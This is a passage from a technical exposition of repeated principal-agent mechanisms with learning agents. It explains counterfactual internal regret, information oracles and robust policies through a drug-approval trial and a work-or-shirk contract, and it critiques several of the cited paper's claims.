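The state is 1 for the first half of the rounds and 2 for the second half. A player who wants no swap regret whatever happens must choose A throughout the first half, since the state might never change. In the second half she can choose A in at most a quarter of all rounds, because otherwise she would have earned more by replacing A with C everywhere. She cannot choose C, because B would earn her more, so she chooses B in the remaining rounds. With no advance information, she earns at least 1/4 per round on average, while no single action would have earned more than 0. Hartline and colleagues conclude that no learner with low swap regret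 against every opponent can always avoid looking informed.

Limits on external and swap regret do not rule out the selective regulator. When she predicts every drug, no replacement could improve her decisions. When she follows the trials, she gives the best constant response in every round. She therefore has no positive external or swap regret in either case. Camara and colleagues compare her to the hare in Aesop's fable. If the tortoise and the hare each have an hour to cover a mile, the tortoise has to hurry, but the hare can rest or run in circles and still finish in time.

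Swap regret does reveal the regulator who makes deliberate mistakes, but barely. When she plans to approve a drug regardless of the result, she would do better to approve it only if it passes. With the 96 per cent trial, she would gain about 0.01 per drug by doing this.

Collina and colleagues find a similar gap in contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the revenue. They let the replacement rule depend on the policy, the agent's response and the response that the principal recommends. They give a simple example in which, if a mechanism allows some learner to keep this regret low on every sequence, at least one learner that does so leaves the principal with regret that does not vanish. They therefore also assume that the agent has no secret information.

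### Using information under every policy

Counterfactual internal regret (CIR) holds a better-informed agent to a stricter standard by taking her information into account. Camara and colleagues define her information in a round, Iₜ, as a list of the policy the mechanism chose, her response to it, and the response she would have given under each fixed policy. The possible lists form the information partition, which groups together rounds with the same information. The information does not depend on which policy the principal uses, because the list covers all of them.

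Suppose the regulator follows the trials and is right 51 per cent of the time, but would have predicted every drug's quality correctly if the company had opened differently. Her information includes the decisions she would have made after that other opening, and these reveal each drug's quality. If she had used them, she would have been right every time, so her CIR is about 0.49.

| What the regulator does | Approval rate | External regret | Swap regret | CIR |
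|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trials, but would have predicted after the other opening | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Predicts every drug | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuses her predictions | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | at least 0.01 |

Camara and colleagues require CIR to be low under the mechanism and under every fixed policy. In a presentation of the paper, they call this requirement counterfactual calibration, meaning that if the agent reveals useful information under one policy, she must use it under the others too. The selective regulator fails because her CIR is high after one of the two openings. The regulator who makes deliberate mistakes also fails, since CIR is never lower than swap regret, but in this example the only proof of her failure is that small gain of 0.01.

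A regulator who can predict every drug and has no CIR will predict every drug after either opening, so the company's approval rate is 49 per cent in both cases. The company earns half of what it would earn from an uninformed regulator, but it has no regret, because no other trial would have done better. A limit on CIR only stops the agent from making her use of her information depend on the principal's past choices. It does not reduce the principal's loss from that information.

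### How demanding is CIR?

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of policies. With ten policies and two responses, there are 10 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 lists, and an agent may have to learn a good response for each. Camara and colleagues concede that this may be too much to expect when both the states and the learner are badly behaved. They consider it more reasonable when the states have some statistical regularity, such as when they are drawn independently from the same distribution.

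The agent needs low CIR only on the states that occur. A Bayesian agent achieves this if her beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that states occur about as often as she expects. An agent with simple behaviour faces far fewer than 20,480 cases. If she would give the same response in every round under each fixed policy, those responses do not help her tell one round from another.

A harder problem is that the principal cannot check the assumption. He sees at most how the agent responded to the policies he chose, but CIR also depends on how she would have responded to the policies he didn't choose. If the agent runs a known algorithm, somebody could replay it on the same states with different policies, but a company dealing with a human regulator has to trust that she is consistent.

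The agent can, however, meet the requirement simply if the principal publishes a calibrated forecast of the state in each round. Calibration means, for example, that about 40 per cent of the drugs he gives a 40 per cent chance of high quality are in fact high-quality. The agent takes the forecast as her belief and chooses the best response to the current policy. Camara and colleagues call this the common forecast learner. It works because each forecast is right on average over the rounds in which he issues it, so the response that looks best beforehand is also close to the best in hindsight. The agent reveals nothing beyond the forecast, because her response depends only on the forecast and the policy.

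They prove that the agent's CIR then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), apart from a small error from rounding the forecasts. This holds even if the replacement rule can also depend on the forecast. Halving her regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds, but the principal's own forecasts improve at the same slow rate. She does not need to trust his motives, because she can compare his past forecasts with the states. But if she has better information of her own, she gives it up by following his forecast.

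### Why the principal ignores past responses

All three measures change the agent's responses but keep the principal's policies fixed. This comparison is fair only if the principal would have chosen the same policies anyway.

Suppose the principal lowers his price for the task whenever the agent accepts. An agent with a cost of 1 may then turn down 1.50 today so that he does not offer less tomorrow. Refusing adds 0.50 to her measured regret for the round, although it may earn her more in the long run. An assumption of low regret would exclude this sensible behavior. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise notes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

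Camara and colleagues avoid the problem with nonresponsive mechanisms, which choose policies from past states and past policies but ignore past responses. The agent's response then affects her payoff only in the current round. However patient she is, she has no reason to give up a gain today to influence later policies, so low regret is in her interest. They emphasise that this is the principal's choice, not an assumption about the agent. Collina and colleagues point out that such a mechanism also works when the principal cannot observe the agent's responses, as under hidden action.

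The principal gives up the chance to learn from the agent's actions, but that chance may be worth little if the agent is patient. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers a price to the same buyer. If the seller draws prices at random, the buyer does best to accept exactly when the price is below her value, but if he tries to exploit her answers, she can change them. The paper proves that when the buyer values future gains as much as present ones, no pricing algorithm can guarantee the seller low regret.

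The case for ignoring responses is weaker when the agent can distort them only to a limited extent. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) analyses a principal who estimates the agent's private information from her past behaviour, when she knows his method. If she is approximately rational, a simple learning rule keeps his worst-case regret within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In one example her manipulation helps him, because it partly corrects a bias in his estimates.

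A nonresponsive mechanism also depends on the principal learning the state after each round, which he often cannot do. In the work-or-shirk contract, if the agent works and succeeds, neither party finds out whether the task was moderate or trivial. The principal then has to learn from his own payoffs, which depend on what the agent did.

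## How does an information oracle remove the asymmetry?

A limit on CIR makes the agent use her information consistently, but the principal still does not know what that information is. Camara and colleagues begin with the easiest case, in which he can learn it from an information oracle. They prove that, in the long run, he then does as well as if he and the agent shared a prior that accounted for everything her behaviour reveals.

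### What the oracle provides

In round t, the oracle is a function Ωₜ that takes any policy the principal might choose and returns the information Iₜ that the agent's learner would generate, given the history so far. Iₜ is the list of the agent's actual and hypothetical responses on which CIR is based. The principal can query the oracle about as many policies as he likes before he commits to one.

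The oracle reveals how the regulator would respond, but not the state, which here is the drug's quality. If the company asks about a trial that passes half of the low-quality drugs, it learns only whether she would approve a drug that passed. The company has to work out from experience how her response relates to quality. If 90 per cent of the drugs she would have approved turned out to be high-quality, her willingness to approve the next one is evidence that it is high-quality too, even if the company does not know why she is right so often.

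A principal with an information oracle knows a great deal about the agent. In the formal model, the learner is a function of the public history and the current policy, so any private data the agent has are built into the function. A copy of the agent's software would therefore not give the principal an oracle if the software also used data that the principal could not see.

### What anticipation is worth

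The work-or-shirk contract shows what the principal can gain. In this contract, 80 per cent of the tasks are moderate, 10 per cent are trivial and 10 per cent are impossible.

| Who can anticipate the difficulty | Payment for success | Principal earns | Agent gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 | 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| Only the agent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The agent, and the principal through an oracle | 1 if she would work for it, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

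An informed agent works only on the moderate tasks, which saves effort and raises the total from 0.8 to 1.0. But if the principal cannot anticipate what she knows, he also pays her 1 for each trivial task, which takes her no effort, so she earns an information rent of 0.1 on average. With an oracle, he can check beforehand whether she would work for a payment of 1, and offer it only if she would. Otherwise he offers nothing and keeps the full 2 whenever the task turns out to be trivial. He earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0.

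The principal cannot use the oracle to tell trivial tasks from impossible ones, because the agent shirks on both no matter how much he pays. But he does not need to tell them apart, since paying nothing is his best policy in both cases.

In the drug trial, suppose the regulator receives a private signal that moves her belief in high quality from 1/3 to either 1/2 or 1/6, with equal probability. The company knows how the signal works but not its outcome. To persuade her when her belief is 1/6, a trial can pass at most a fifth of the low-quality drugs. She then approves every drug that passes, whatever her signal, and the approval rate is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.47. The company does slightly better by running no trial, because she approves without one when her belief is 1/2. This gives an approval rate of 1/2, and no trial design gives a higher one.

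With an oracle, the company can adapt the trial to her signal. When her belief is 1/2, the company runs no trial and she approves every drug. When her belief is 1/6, the trial passes a fifth of the low-quality drugs, and she approves a third of all drugs. On average she approves 2/3 of drugs, the same as if she had no signal.

| What the regulator knows before the trial | Approval rate without an oracle | Approval rate with an oracle |
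|---|---|---|
| Only that a third of drugs are high-quality | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A signal that moves her belief to 1/2 or 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The drug's quality | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the regulator already knows each drug's quality, so the company can use the oracle to anticipate all her decisions but cannot change them with any trial. The oracle removes the asymmetry between them but not her information. In the middle row, removing the asymmetry is enough to restore the full 2/3. The best approval rate there is twice her belief as long as that belief is at most 1/2, so a signal that keeps her belief in that range does not change the average approval rate.

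### The mechanism step by step

These calculations assume that the company knows what each signal means. In the repeated game it has no prior and must learn this from the states. Before the first round, the principal chooses a finite grid of policies, a finite grid of forecasts and a small number ε, which determines how much room he leaves for the agent's mistakes. In each round, Camara and colleagues have him do the following:

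1. He queries the oracle about every policy on the grid.
2. He treats the complete list of answers as the context of the round.
3. He obtains a forecast πₜ of the state from a forecaster that he runs only for this context, and which therefore uses only the states from earlier rounds with the same answers.
4. He finds the robust policy for πₜ, as if πₜ were a common prior, and plays the nearest policy on the grid.
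5. When the state becomes known, he updates the forecaster for this context.

The principal asks about the agent's response to every policy, though he will use only one, because the policy he uses depends on his forecast, and the forecast depends on the answers. If the context contained only her response to the policy he was about to choose, he would need to know the policy before he could choose it. Camara and colleagues point out that this circular problem may have no solution.

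Suppose the grid contains two options, a trial that passes a fifth of the low-quality drugs and no trial. When the regulator's belief is 1/2, she would approve under both. When it is 1/6, she would approve only drugs that passed the trial. These two patterns of response give the company two contexts. After enough rounds, it has seen that about half of the drugs in the first context and about a sixth of those in the second are high-quality. It has recovered her beliefs without asking for them or knowing how she formed them.

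### How the forecaster works

The principal needs forecasts that are calibrated whatever the sequence of states. He cannot judge them by his own past earnings, because those depend on the agent's responses, which a nonresponsive mechanism has to ignore. Camara and colleagues instead give each forecast an artificial score that depends only on the state. A forecast π that gives each state z the probability π(z) scores

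S(π, y) = 2π(y) − Σ_z π(z)²

if the state turns out to be y. This is the quadratic scoring rule. With two states, a forecast x for high quality scores 1 − 2(1 − x)² if the drug is high-quality and 1 − 2x² if it is not. If a share f of the drugs is high-quality, forecasting x every time lowers the average score by 2(x − f)² compared with forecasting f, so the best constant forecast is the true frequency.

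The forecaster then only has to avoid swap regret in this score. Suppose 60 per cent of the drugs were high-quality in the rounds where it forecast 40 per cent. Forecasting 60 per cent in those rounds instead would have raised the score by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 per round. If swap regret tends to zero, the share of rounds with gains like this must also tend to zero, so nearly all forecasts must match the frequencies up to the spacing of the grid.

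Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a general algorithm with this property in 2007. It runs one simple learning algorithm for each forecast on the grid. Each simple algorithm searches for the best replacement for its forecast by giving more weight to replacements that would have scored well in the past. The main algorithm then finds probabilities for the forecasts that stay the same when each forecast is replaced according to these weights, and uses those probabilities to draw a forecast at random. Its swap regret is then no greater than the combined external regret of the simple algorithms, which is small.

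The random draw is necessary. If the forecaster were predictable, the drugs might be bad whenever it forecast more than 50 per cent and good whenever it forecast less, and its forecasts would never be calibrated. Because the draw is random, the guarantees below limit the principal's expected regret.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If good and bad drugs alternate, a forecaster that always gives a 50 per cent chance that a drug is good is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The separate contexts make the forecasts useful. If the regulator would approve exactly the good drugs, one context contains only good drugs and the other only bad ones, so the forecasts approach 100 per cent in the first and 0 per cent in the second.

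### Leaving room for mistakes

The best trial and the best contract in the earlier examples left the agent indifferent, so a slight error could cost the principal most of his payoff. Camara and colleagues avoid this by assuming that she may choose any response, or any random mixture of responses, that gives her at least her optimum minus ε. For a policy p and a prior π, the principal's worst case is

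α(p, π, ε) = min over such responses of his expected payoff.

The robust policy maximises α. It typically gives the agent a margin, meaning that the response the principal wants is better for her than the alternatives by a definite amount. In the work-or-shirk contract, raising the payment for success from 1.25 to 1.30 gives her a margin of 0.8 × 1.30 − 1 = 0.04. In the drug trial, the company creates a margin by letting fewer low-quality drugs pass.

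A margin protects the principal against errors in the agent's beliefs and choices. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's belief after a message is off by at most ε, her best response to that belief gives her a payoff within 2ε of her true optimum. They also cover agents who choose better responses more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best.

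Camara and colleagues prove that if the agent falls short by ε + e instead of ε, the principal's worst case drops by at most a further e/ε. The worst case falls as her permitted shortfall grows, but ever more slowly, because she can mix two permitted responses and get the average of their shortfalls. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the worst case falls by at most 1 as the shortfall grows from 0 to ε. That is an average rate of at most 1/ε, and the worst case cannot fall faster than this once the shortfall exceeds ε.

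### Why the mechanism works

The proof starts by grouping the rounds by the agent's information. Within a group, the principal's policy, the agent's response to it and her responses under each fixed policy are the same in every round, up to the spacing of the grids, so only the state varies. The principal's average payoff in the group therefore equals his expected payoff in a one-round game whose common prior is the group's empirical distribution, the share of its rounds in which each state occurred. If 30 per cent of the drugs in a group are high-quality, the company's average payoff there equals its expected payoff in a one-round game with a 0.3 prior probability of high quality.

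The same holds for the agent, so her regret in the group is how far her response falls short of the optimum in that one-round game. Averaged over all rounds, these shortfalls are at most her CIR.

The principal does not know a group's empirical distribution in advance, but his forecasts come close to it. A group may include rounds from several contexts, because the forecaster also takes account of the agent's responses to policies that the principal does not end up using. The forecast is still close for the whole group, because a forecast that is close to the frequencies in each context is also close to the frequencies in all of them combined.

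In each group, then, the principal plays a policy that is nearly robust for the right prior, and the agent's shortfall is small on average. He gets at least the robust payoff, minus her shortfall divided by ε. No fixed policy could have earned him more than the best case for that prior, plus a similar correction. This upper bound requires a limit on her CIR under the fixed policies too. Without that limit, she could have served him much better under another policy, as the selective regulator did, and he would regret his choice.

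The cost of robustness is the difference between the best-case payoff and the robust payoff. If this cost is proportional to ε, the principal's regret is at most on the order of ε + CIR/ε, plus the errors from forecasting and rounding.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 in the full version of the paper states the result precisely. Let C be the number of possible contexts, n the number of states and F the number of forecasts on the grid. The principal's expected regret is then at most

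O(ε) + (1/ε) × [O(CIR) + Õ((C/T)^(1/4) × √(nF)) + O(√δ) + O(δ_R + δ_P)]

where δ, δ_R and δ_P are the spacings of the grids for forecasts, responses and policies. O hides constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithms.

| Term | Source | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| O(ε) | The margin the principal gives the agent | Choose a smaller ε |
| O(CIR) | The agent's mistakes | The principal cannot |
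| (C/T)^(1/4) × √(nF) | Forecasts that are not yet calibrated | Play more rounds |
| √δ, δ_R and δ_P | Rounding | Use finer grids |

The bracketed terms are all divided by ε, so a smaller margin makes the principal more vulnerable to errors. If they sum to x, his best choice of ε is near √x, and his regret is then also of order √x. An error of 0.0001 would mean a regret of about 0.01, ignoring constants. Refining the forecast grid also makes calibration harder, because the forecaster has more forecasts to calibrate. Regret vanishes if CIR tends to zero and the principal reduces ε and the grid spacings slowly enough as T grows.

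The theorem has four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and small changes in a policy or a response have small effects on both payoffs.
- The agent's CIR is low on the states that occur, both under the mechanism and under every fixed policy in the comparison.
- The cost of robustness is at most proportional to ε.
- If two forecasts lead to nearly the same robust policy, any average of the two forecasts leads to nearly that policy as well.

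The last assumption is needed because the principal's forecasts can vary in ways the agent does not notice. Suppose an employer lets a worker choose her own method when he is sure which method suits the job, and prescribes a safe one when he is unsure. He then leaves the choice to her under either of two confident but opposite forecasts, although he would prescribe the safe method under their average. If she cannot tell which forecast he has made, leaving the choice to her is a mistake. Camara and colleagues can drop the assumption if the agent also makes good use of the principal's forecast, for instance because the principal publishes it.

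In the full version of their paper, Camara and colleagues call this section "Mechanism for an Informed Principal". The title can mislead readers because economists normally use "informed principal" for a principal with private information of his own. Silvers (2006), in *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard*, applies the phrase to a landlord who knows better than a newly arrived sharecropper how effort affects the harvest. Silvers finds that a principal who learns more about how effort affects results before offering the contract may earn less than if he had learned nothing. The published conference version uses the clearer heading "Mechanism for a Known Learner".

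### More than an absence of regret

The mechanism gives the principal more than low regret. Let V*(π) be his best payoff in a one-round game with common prior π, when the agent breaks ties in his favour. If a group with information I contains n_I rounds and has the empirical distribution π̂_I, his average payoff approaches

(1/T) Σ_I n_I V*(π̂_I)

This is what he would earn if, in every round, both parties knew the frequencies of the states given the agent's information.

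This benchmark is at least as high as what any fixed policy earns, and often higher. In the drug trial with beliefs of 1/2 and 1/6, the mechanism approaches an approval rate of 2/3, while the best fixed trial achieves 1/2, so the company's regret is about −1/6. In the contract with an informed agent, the principal earns about 1.0, compared with 0.9 from the best fixed contract.

### Is robustness as cheap as the theorem assumes?

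Camara and colleagues report that the cost of robustness is proportional to ε in both of their examples, but a hand calculation gives a different answer for the drug trial.

Let π now be the chance that a drug is high quality, which is below 1/2, and suppose high-quality drugs always pass the trial. Let m be the regulator's margin, the amount she gains on average per drug from approving the drugs that pass instead of rejecting them. When m is zero, the approval rate is 2π. Each low-quality drug that the company stops from passing lowers the approval rate and raises the margin by the same amount, so the approval rate is 2π − m.

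Suppose the regulator now rejects each passing drug with probability ε/m. She loses (ε/m) × m = ε, which is exactly what the definition allows, and the approval rate becomes

(2π − m)(1 − ε/m) = 2π − m − 2πε/m + ε

The company maximises this with a margin of √(2πε), which guarantees an approval rate of 2π − 2√(2πε) + ε. If the regulator's mistakes helped the company instead, the rate could reach 2π + ε. The loss from robustness is the difference, 2√(2πε), which for small ε is much larger than any fixed multiple of ε. With π = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, the best margin is 0.08 and the guaranteed approval rate falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

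Lin and Chen derive the same guarantee for the same example, and show that no other trial improves on it. They attribute the square root to the agent's freedom to randomise. An agent who falls short by δ on average may make a mistake of size √δ with probability √δ, and the principal can lose his whole payoff each time. If the agent cannot randomise, the principal's loss is again proportional to δ.

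This also explains the discrepancy. The trial that Camara and colleagues describe as robust has a margin of just ε, so the regulator could reject every drug and still be within ε of her optimum. A margin slightly above ε would be enough if she could not randomise, but their definition allows her to. The work-or-shirk contract has the same problem, and by a similar calculation the principal's guaranteed payoff there falls by about 1.64√ε.

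A more general theorem in an appendix to the full version drops this assumption and replaces O(ε) with the actual cost of robustness. In the drug trial, the bound is then of order √ε + x/ε, where x again stands for the errors in the brackets. With the best choice of ε, the bound is of order x^(1/3) instead of x^(1/2), so regret still vanishes, but the guarantee improves more slowly.

The company can recover the better rate by choosing the margin directly. Within a group of rounds, the regulator's response is constant, so she approves either all the passing drugs or none. She loses m per round by rejecting them, so she can reject them in at most about a fraction x/m of the rounds. The company loses about m from the margin and x/m from her mistakes, so a margin near √x keeps its total loss on the order of √x. The conclusion of Theorem 1 therefore holds in the drug trial, although one of the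 theorem's assumptions fails. In a closely related model with a common prior, Lin and Chen prove that no strategy can guarantee the principal a loss of smaller order in this example.

### The price of using everything she reveals

The number of contexts is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the agent has two possible responses, the principal compares himself with ten fixed policies, and his grid also contains ten policies. The oracle's answers give the agent's response to each policy on the grid, given the actual history, and the response she would give to each fixed policy if he had used it from the start. That makes 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million, possible contexts. Each additional policy on the grid doubles the number.

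The forecaster has to learn separately in each context, which is why the theorem contains the ratio C/T. With a million contexts, reducing the factor (C/T)^(1/4) to 0.1 takes about ten billion rounds. The theorem and its proof multiply the forecasting error by only the fourth root of the number of contexts, about 32 in this example, although the paper's introduction multiplies it by the full number.

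The bound has to cover every learner with low CIR, including one whose responses vary pointlessly in a million different ways. Most learners would use far fewer contexts. For example, a Bayesian regulator who faces ten trials of increasing strictness approves the drugs that pass if the trial is strict enough for her current belief. Her answers can form only 11 patterns, so about 110,000 rounds would reduce the same factor to 0.1. But a principal who could rely on such regular behaviour would already know a lot about her.

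Camara and colleagues call the result pedagogical because they consider access to an oracle unrealistic and because their later mechanisms avoid both the oracle and the exponential number of contexts. Its value is in separating two roles of the common prior. A common prior lets the principal predict how the agent will respond, and it also restricts the agent to behaving like a Bayesian with particular beliefs. An oracle preserves the principal's knowledge of the agent's behaviour but lets that behaviour vary much more widely.

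The agent's incentives are a further reason for caution. In the task worth 4 to the principal, an oracle lets him offer exactly the agent's cost of 1 or 2, so she earns no rent. If she knew that he had an oracle, she would do better if she were disposed to refuse every price below 2. He would then always offer 2, and she would lose nothing under the mechanism by being so disposed.

The theorem excludes this bluff only because it also limits her CIR under the fixed policies. At a fixed price of 1.50, she would turn down a profit of 0.50 whenever her cost was 1, so her CIR would be at least 0.25. But she never faces that price under the mechanism, so she has no reason to care how she would have done at that price. The mechanism is nonresponsive because it ignores her past responses, but it depends on her learner, so she can still gain by choosing a different learner.

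## What does the principal lose without the oracle?

Without an oracle, the principal can still forecast the state from past states, but he no longer knows how the agent will respond to his policy. Camara and colleagues propose two mechanisms that don't require this knowledge. The first is for an agent who knows no more than the principal, and its regret vanishes in the long run under certain conditions. The second allows for an agent who knows more, but it can leave the principal with a lasting loss.

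### An agent who knows no more than the principal

The mechanism for an uninformed agent is simpler than the one with the oracle. The principal runs a single forecaster that uses only past states and chooses the robust policy for each forecast, as before.

This works only if the agent behaves as if she had the same forecast. Camara and colleagues therefore require her external regret to be at least −η, for some small η, under the mechanism and under every fixed policy in the comparison. Her CIR must still be low.

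Together, the two conditions limit what her information is worth to her. Her actual payoff enters CIR and external regret in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference:

CIR − external regret = best payoff with her information − best payoff without it

If her CIR is at most 0.01 and her external regret is at least −0.01, her information is worth at most 0.02 per round. The regulator who predicts every drug has information worth 0.49, so she does not count as uninformed.

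The value of a signal depends on the policy, so the limit has to hold under every policy. For example, the regulator's signal moves her belief that a drug is high-quality from 1/3 to either 1/2 or 1/6. If the company runs the trial that passes half of the low-quality drugs, she decides correctly 79 per cent of the time with the signal and 67 per cent without it. If the company runs no trial, the signal has no value to her, because rejecting every drug is a best response to both beliefs.

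When the agent's information is worthless and she makes no mistakes, the best constant response is also a best response in every group of rounds that she can tell apart. She therefore gives that response every time, unless another is equally good in one of those groups. The principal's forecasts match the frequencies of the states in the rounds where he uses a given policy, so he is right to treat them as her beliefs. The rest of the argument is the same as with the oracle.

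No learning algorithm can guarantee both conditions on every sequence. Camara and colleagues note that exponential weights, a standard algorithm that favours responses that have done well so far, never has negative external regret on average. But low CIR requires low swap regret, and a learner who guarantees low swap regret will sometimes look informed. The principal has to assume that this does not happen on the actual sequence of states.

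### Information that is useless to the agent can still hurt the principal

In a footnote, Camara and colleagues use a simple game to show why the exception for equally good responses matters. There are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets a payoff of zero whatever happens. The principal chooses between a risky policy, which gives him 1 if the agent's choice matches the state and −1 if it does not, and a safe policy, which always gives him a small loss, say 0.1.

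If the agent has no signal, the risky policy earns him 0 on average, so he chooses it. If the principal knows the state and always picks the other number, he loses 1 in every round, and his regret for not having played safe is 0.9. Every measure of the principal's regret is zero, because nothing she does affects her own payoff.

Camara and colleagues exclude such games with an alignment assumption, which requires that a signal of little use to the agent also matters little to the principal. It has two parts:

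- Under the robust policy, a signal lowers the principal's worst case by at most a constant multiple of its value to the agent, plus a term of order ε.
- Under any policy, a signal raises his best case above the best he could achieve without it by at most a similar amount.

There is a limit on his best case because regret depends on what the fixed policies would have earned. In the risky game, the agent could match the state under a fixed risky policy but mismatch it under the mechanism, and he would then regret not having used the fixed policy.

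### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 1, apart from the oracle, and adds alignment and the lower limit on external regret. In the notation of Theorem 1, the principal's expected regret is then at most

O(ε) + O(η) + (1/ε) × [O(CIR) + Õ(T^(−1/4) × √(nF)) + O(√δ) + O(δ_R + δ_P)]

Because the principal now learns from all rounds together, the factor (C/T)^(1/4) becomes T^(−1/4). This removes C, the number of contexts, which grew exponentially with the number of policies. The new factor falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, compared with ten billion in the earlier example.

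The principal's average payoff approaches what he would earn if both parties knew how often each state occurs in the rounds where he uses a given policy. This benchmark can be lower than the one with the oracle, which also accounts for the agent's information, but here the agent has no useful information.

### Do the examples satisfy alignment?

The full version of the paper reports that the drug trial and the work-or-shirk contract both satisfy the alignment assumption. Neither does.

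Suppose a third of drugs are high-quality and the company leaves the regulator a margin of 0.08, the best choice for ε = 0.01. Without a private signal, she approves every drug that passes, which is 59 per cent of all drugs. If a signal identifies some of the high-quality drugs, amounting to 8.1 per cent of all drugs, she approves only those, because slightly more than half of the other drugs that pass are low-quality. The approval rate falls from 59 to 8.1 per cent, although the signal raises her share of right decisions by only 0.1 percentage points.

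A fully revealing trial would have got a third of the drugs approved, so the company's regret is about 0.25. If that is the only trial in the comparison, the regulator meets every condition on her regret. Her CIR is zero, and her external regret is −0.001 under the mechanism and zero under the fully revealing trial. A smaller margin does not help, because an even weaker signal is then enough to make her reject most of the drugs. So without alignment, the conclusion of Theorem 2 can fail in the paper's main example.

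The company is safer if the comparison also includes the trial that passes half of the low-quality drugs and leaves the regulator no margin. Her signal would be worth 0.081 to her under that trial, so she would count as informed. If her information is worth at most v under that trial, a company that leaves her a margin of m loses at most about (2/3) × v/m of its approvals because of her signal. With a margin near √v, the company's total loss is on the order of √v, which shrinks to zero as her information becomes worthless.

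The contract also violates the other part of the assumption. If the principal pays 1 for success, an agent gains nothing from knowing how difficult each task is, because working on a moderate task only covers her cost. But if she knows and works on the moderate tasks, the principal earns 0.9, compared with at most 0.675 from an agent without a signal.

Collina and colleagues call alignment assumptions of this kind "restrictive and not commonly satisfied". They accept that an agent might break an exact tie in the principal's favour, since she loses nothing by doing so, but find it much less reasonable to expect her to give up small gains for his benefit. Near-ties are hard to avoid here because the forecasts are only approximately calibrated. In some problems, Collina and colleagues can replace the assumption with policies that have no harmful near-ties.

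Camara and colleagues prove that the bound in Theorem 2 also holds without alignment if the principal publishes his forecasts and the agent takes them as her beliefs.

### An agent who may know more

A regulator often knows more than the company, for example because she has seen confidential data on similar drugs. Camara and colleagues describe what she might know with an information structure, which gives the probability of each signal in each state. The agent sees a signal drawn with these probabilities before she responds. The principal knows how likely each state is, but not the signal or the information structure.

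In the repeated game, the regulator's behaviour defines an information structure after the fact. Suppose the company has used the same trial for 300 drugs, 100 of them high-quality, and the regulator's actual and hypothetical responses divide the drugs into two groups of 150, one with 75 high-quality drugs and the other with 25. She has behaved as if she had received a signal that occurred for 75 per cent of high-quality drugs and 37.5 per cent of low-quality ones.

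The company does not know this information structure in advance, so it needs a policy that does well whatever the structure is. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced this kind of requirement, informational robustness, in 2013. An informationally robust policy has the best worst case over all information structures and over all responses within ε of the agent's optimum.

The mechanism for an informed agent uses the same single forecaster as the mechanism for an uninformed agent. The only difference is that the principal chooses the informationally robust policy for each forecast instead of the robust policy.

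The cost of informational robustness, ∇(π), is the principal's best-case payoff minus the highest payoff he can guarantee, when the states have distribution π and the agent makes no mistakes. He gets the best-case payoff when the policy and the agent's information structure are both the best ones for him. A policy's guarantee is his payoff from it under the information structure that is worst for him given that policy.

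Theorem 3 limits his expected regret to

(1/T) Σ_p n_p ∇(π̂_p) + O(ε) + (1/ε) × [the same bracket as in Theorem 2]

Here n_p is the number of rounds in which he uses policy p, and π̂_p gives the frequencies of the states in those rounds. The theorem assumes that CIR is low, that the cost of informational robustness rises at most in proportion to ε, and that averages of forecasts satisfy a condition like the one in Theorem 1. It doesn't require alignment or a lower limit on external regret. The terms after the sum vanish in the long run, as in Theorem 2, but the sum remains.

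### The cost in the drug trial

Suppose a third of drugs are high-quality. If the regulator has no private signal, the company can achieve an approval rate of 2/3. No trial can do better, whatever signal she has, by the same argument.

The highest approval rate the company can guarantee is 1/3. No trial does better when the regulator already knows each drug's quality, and a fully revealing trial achieves 1/3 whatever signal she has, because she then learns nothing more from the signal. The loss from informational robustness is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

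To get its guarantee, the company gives up approvals it could have won from an uninformed regulator. For each low-quality drug it lets pass, up to half of all the low-quality drugs, it gains one approval if the regulator has no signal and loses one in the worst case. The worst signal identifies some of the high-quality drugs and leaves the rest mixed with an equal number of low-quality drugs that passed, so she can reject every drug in the mix.

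A fully revealing trial is the informationally robust choice for every forecast, so the mechanism prescribes one every time and works without forecasts. Such a trial also avoids the problem with near-ties, because a regulator within ε of her optimum can wrongly reject at most a share ε of the drugs.

A company that dislikes full disclosure might look for another trial with the same guarantee. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) summarises a method for this proposed by Dworczak and Pavan. The principal first finds all the policies with the best guarantee, then picks the one that would serve him best under some conjecture, such as that the agent has no private information. The conjecture makes no difference in the drug trial, because any trial that lets some low-quality drugs pass has a lower guarantee. The company can do better only if it can rule out some signals.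 The same paper reports that Hu and Weng have worked out the best guarantees for various degrees of uncertainty about these signals.

### The cost in the work-or-shirk contract

The full version of the paper incorrectly states that the best contract against an unknown signal is the ordinary common-prior contract, which pays 1.25 for success. At 1.25, an agent with no signal is indifferent between working and shirking. If a signal identifies even a few of the moderate tasks, the share of moderate tasks among the remaining tasks falls below 80 per cent, and she shirks on all the remaining tasks. The principal's earnings can fall almost to 0.075, less than the 0.2 he would earn by paying nothing.

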